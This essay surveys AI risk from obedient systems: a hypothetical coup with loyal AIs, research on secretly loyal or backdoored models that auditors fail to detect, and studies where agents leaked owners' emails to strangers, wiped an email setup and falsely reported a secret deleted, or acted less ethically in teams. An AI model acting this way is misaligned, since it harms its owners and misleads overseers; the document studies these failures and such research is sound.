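Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify the use of AI by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems they delegate it to. The number of people comes first in each label, so "multi/single" means several people and one AI. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
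|---|---|---|
| One person or united institution | Single/single: a doctor and a diagnostic assistant | Single/multi: a company running thousands of coding agents |
| Several people or institutions | Multi/single: three ministries sharing one planning system | Multi/multi: rival states and firms, each with its own AIs |

An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger don't settle when an institution meets this condition. A company whose board is trying to sack its chief executive probably doesn't, even if it did a week earlier.

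In 2020 most technical research on catastrophic risk concerned the single/single case, in which one AI serves one person. Critch and Krueger doubt that this case would last long, for four reasons. Outsiders would want a share in controlling any powerful AI. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never expected to succeed. The creators could make money by selling copies, and other research groups would try to build their own. A reliable way of making one AI faithful to one person would therefore soon lead to many AIs, each faithful to someone different.

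They also describe a danger for which no single principal is responsible. Group A runs a powerful AI that lacks one crucial ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that provides that ability, and Group A's AI finds and uses it. Neither group built the resulting system alone, and nobody made sure that people could survive it.

### Three obedient systems and one seizure of power

Suppose a president, a large technology company and a neighbouring government each have a powerful AI. All three AIs are intent aligned with their principals and never make mistakes. The president loses an election and orders the presidential AI to stop the count, freeze opponents' bank accounts and take over the broadcasters, and it obeys. The other two AIs notice immediately, but they intervene only if their principals want them to.

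The company might accept a government contract in exchange for staying out. The neighbour might fight, perhaps to take a disputed province, or it might stand aside because it would benefit from a divided country next door. Suppose neither can stop the president alone, but together they can. The table gives invented values for how well the company ends up.

| What the company does | If the neighbour resists | If the neighbour stands aside |
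|---|---|---|
| Resists | 25 | 5 |
| Stands aside without a deal | 10 | 10 |
| Stands aside with a deal | 20 | 20 |

Without a deal, the company should resist if it thinks the neighbour is more than 25% likely to do the same. Once the president offers a deal, that threshold rises to 75%. The deal is worth less to the company than a successful defence, but it can still prevent one. The voters don't appear in the table because none of the three AIs works for them.

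Every system in this story is aligned with its principal, so a catastrophe could happen without a rogue AI. The one-rogue-system argument could be restated to say that one ruthless principal with a powerful, obedient AI is enough. The checking reply is also weaker. It assumes that most systems will be aligned, which is true of all three here, but it also assumes that aligned systems will try to stop the bad one, and they will do so only if their principals want them to.

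One could call the president's AI misaligned because it acts against the public. That preserves the original argument, but by the same standard the company's AI is misaligned when it takes the deal. A defender of the reply who counts the company's AI as good therefore has to show that it would protect the public when its principal does not want to.

### How obedience concentrates power

Simon Friederich, who with Leonard Dung criticised the idea of "solving" alignment, argues that AIs which always try to do what their operators want would create catastrophic risks. Such an AI could give its operators more power than any present technology, including nuclear weapons. The operators might use it to fight a war or set up a dictatorship that nobody could remove. A dictator might also delegate so much to the AI that it ended up in control.

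Friederich borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between the risk of moving to a new situation and the risk of staying in it. The danger from misaligned AI is mostly of the first kind, since it should nearly disappear once people learn to make AIs obedient. The danger from obedient AI lasts as long as the AI exists, because operators change and power can corrupt them. Friederich thinks that even if an AI's operators are good at first, it will almost surely have bad ones eventually.

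That conclusion depends on whether the danger shrinks over time. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1% every year, the cumulative chance would reach 63% over a century. If the yearly chance started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, the cumulative chance would never reach 10%. New laws and institutions might lower the yearly chance like this, but Friederich doubts that laws about who may use the AI would be enough. An obedient AI would not resist a leader who broke those laws, so other people would have to resist him while he had the AI's help.

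Rulers currently depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a government also can't safely antagonise its army and police too much, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Replacing soldiers, police and officials with AI weakens both restraints. This is why researchers at Forethought worry about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power without needing many human supporters.

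A coup of this kind might also help a misaligned AI. One contributor to the discussion of AI-enabled coups argues that the plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power, and could not easily use people to control those AIs at the same time. If so, the risk from bad principals adds to the risk from bad systems.

### Loyalties that nobody has disclosed

In the example, everyone at least knows that the AI takes orders from the president. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) studies AIs that work for somebody without their users, operators or auditors knowing. The hidden principal could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. Open loyalties, such as those in a developer's published rules, are at least subject to public criticism and market pressure.

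Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that such loyalties vary in two ways. A narrow one might be active only when the model reads a certain password, while a broad one would have the model look for opportunities all the time. They also differ in whether the model carries out one planned act, such as inserting a particular weakness into code, or chooses whatever would help its hidden principal most.

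The evidence so far is for narrow loyalties. The longer version of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who had realistic means of investigation but could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to tell these models from ordinary ones. Questioning the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. It is not yet known whether anyone can build broad loyalties with current methods.

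The paper also mentions that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If xAI is right, this was not a secret loyalty by the paper's definition, which requires somebody to have caused the loyalty on purpose. But it still shows what undisclosed deference to one person looks like in a public product.

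If one developer built all three AIs in the coup example and secretly made them favour the president, the company and the neighbour could both decide to resist and find their AIs no help. A secret loyalty can thus be a shared flaw that somebody installed deliberately, and it can affect the monitors too. According to the LessWrong post, 32 corrupted training examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into one kind of safety filter. The post therefore recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their testing tools from a source independent of the systems they test. It also recommends that developers restrict access to the training process, even for executives.

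Unlike a vaguer fault, a secret loyalty benefits somebody in particular, so testers can check whether a model treats a likely beneficiary differently from comparable people or organisations. But better alignment techniques may make the problem worse. One author says the scenarios they worry about assume developers are already fairly good at giving a model the goals they choose. As developers get better at this, it matters more who controls the training.

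### The case that rivals will restrain each other

Rival principals can be useful even when their motives are selfish. In the example, the company and the neighbour both lose if the president succeeds, so each has a selfish reason to resist. States have long formed alliances against whichever state threatened to dominate them, and firms report cheating competitors to regulators. Critch and Krueger give two encouraging precedents. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A loosely organised community of engineers agreed on the protocols that run the internet.

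AI could make such cooperation easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that it might monitor arms control agreements, reduce misunderstandings and let countries make binding commitments. If the company and the neighbour could each bind themselves to resist, neither would have to guess what the other would do. But binding commitments would also help coercive diplomacy, as the paper notes. The president could use the same technology to make his bribe or his threats credible.

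Their main argument is that rivalry between the United States and China could become a race with three dangers: the other side might win, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the AIs. A balance of power works best when each side can see how strong the other is. States can count planes and missiles, but nobody can measure an AI's abilities nearly as well, and a secret cyberattack may already have disabled some of the enemy's weapons. Both sides might therefore go to war expecting to win. A state that fears falling permanently behind also has a reason to attack before that happens.

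Some of these fears may be exaggerated. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even if a superintelligence tried to neutralise them. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. They also acknowledge that AI may progress slowly enough for states to adapt, and they don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. So governments could still avoid this dangerous race.

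Friederich adds that nuclear deterrence depends on a line that is fairly clear, because everybody knows when somebody has used a nuclear weapon. But a hostile AI campaign could consist of many small, deniable acts, none of which obviously calls for retaliation. Unplanned interactions are another worry. Critch and Krueger give the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing investors' trading algorithms caused a sudden stock market collapse.

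Even a stable balance may protect only the principals. Two dictators can deter each other for decades while each uses AI to control his own population. Rivalry is a decent safeguard against one principal ruling the world, but it does much less to protect people under a principal they can't remove.

### Agents that obeyed people who did not own them

The systems discussed so far have at least been loyal to somebody. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that real agents can be confused about whom they serve. They gave AI agents email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands, and each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

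The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, unless a request looked openly suspicious. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash supplied the senders and subjects of 124 emails and later the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for that instead.

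In one case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a password secret from Ash's owner and then to delete the email that revealed it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its entire email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. In a later post about the incident, Ash presented itself as an agent that refuses harmful requests even from people in authority.

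Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen. Their software was at an early stage and often broke. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, refused some requests, such as one to forge the sender of an email. Still, a system that can mistake an insistent stranger for its principal is a poor guard, because a rogue AI or a president's aide could talk it out of acting. The same weakness might sometimes let the defenders talk the president's AI into stopping.

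### Well-trained agents that act worse together

One principal can also have many AIs, which is Critch and Krueger's single/multi case. Well-trained agents in a team can catch each other's mistakes, so the team might behave at least as well as one of them alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which bad conduct would bring an advantage. Ten involved giving business advice and were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as one over discriminatory lending. The other two involved writing software, one program to recommend news articles and another to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

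For each task, the researchers compared a single copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with an "AI organization" in which copies of the same model had different jobs. The organizations did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the advice, ethics meant following the principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. People rated 74 of the business proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On average, they gave proposals from single copies an ethics score of 0.72 out of 1, and those from organizations 0.38.

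Single agents refused more often than organizations, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in an AI grader's scores. The transcripts showed another cause: when a manager split a task into pieces, the ethical concerns were often left out of all of them. On the news task, for example, where false articles attracted more views, single agents added fixed safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while organizations simply had a language model pick the articles in 37 of 50.

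The other cause was that agents with narrow jobs ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. The objectors had as little effect as the one agent that refused to join the Hugging Face attack.

The ethics gap varies with the model and the task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the business tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Later models may well do better still. But the experiment does show that a good record for one agent can't replace a test of the group.

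Großmann says more generally that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. He warns that studies of groups mean different things by "aligned". One study he cites counts an agent as aligned if it sticks to its default opinion, and finds that conformity can push a whole population to the opposite opinion. That is far from a catastrophe, but it is the same kind of failure as in Shen and colleagues' organizations, where each agent did its own job and nobody looked after the result.

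### Using one institution to correct another

A similar problem can affect whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in those roles, institutions lose that reason to serve them, even if no AI tries to seize power.

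Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on institutions to correct each other can move the burden onto the state and may weaken it. If AI takes most jobs, for instance, the state can tax the AI companies and support everyone else. But a government that lives on taxes from working citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably content. If citizens live on payments from the government, it no longer needs them in this way and gains a means of pressure over them. Likewise, a state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they read and say.

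They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens. This is only a tendency, since Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But the comparison suggests that institutions face the same problem as AI checkers, which may become dangerous themselves once they are strong enough to stop other AIs.

### Orders that every system should refuse

If obedience is the danger, one remedy is to build AIs that refuse certain orders whoever gives them, such as orders to cancel an election or kill civilians. This would restore some of the protection that comes from soldiers who can say no. In the example, the coup would fail at the first step if the president's own AI refused, and the company and the neighbour would not have to trust each other. Copies of a model are bad at checking each other because they are similar, but here the similarity would help, because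 if one copy refused, the rest probably would too.

But the president is unlikely to call the order a coup. He may say the count is fraudulent and the AI must protect it. The AI then has to judge the facts, perhaps from information the president controls. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's project showed how easily a model can wrongly conclude that a target is legitimate. The president could also divide the plan into harmless-looking tasks for different agents, or leave out the agents that object, as Shen and colleagues' organizations did. Or he could use a system without the rule, or one with a secret exception for him. Refusal therefore protects people only if most of the capable systems refuse and nobody can secretly train them to comply.

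Strict rules also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it during the attack. A short list of forbidden acts would cause fewer mistaken refusals than a general instruction to avoid harm, but it would also miss more harmful acts.

Friederich would go further than refusal. He suggests that democracies might develop AIs that don't follow any particular person's wishes and that resist attempts to take them over, somewhat as universities and constitutional courts are supposed to resist political pressure. But people might be unable to correct such an AI if its judgement were bad. Friederich accepts that it could acquire goals of its own as a by-product, and that these could be catastrophic if they clashed with human welfare. He has since come to think that AI development may have to slow down radically for the transition to go well.

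A more modest rule seems safer. The AI would openly refuse the order, but it would not sabotage its principal or resist being shut down or replaced. A determined president could then replace it, but that takes time and probably the help of engineers, who can refuse too. This rule gives up any protection against other people's AIs, because an AI that follows it would do nothing to stop another AI from carrying out such an order.
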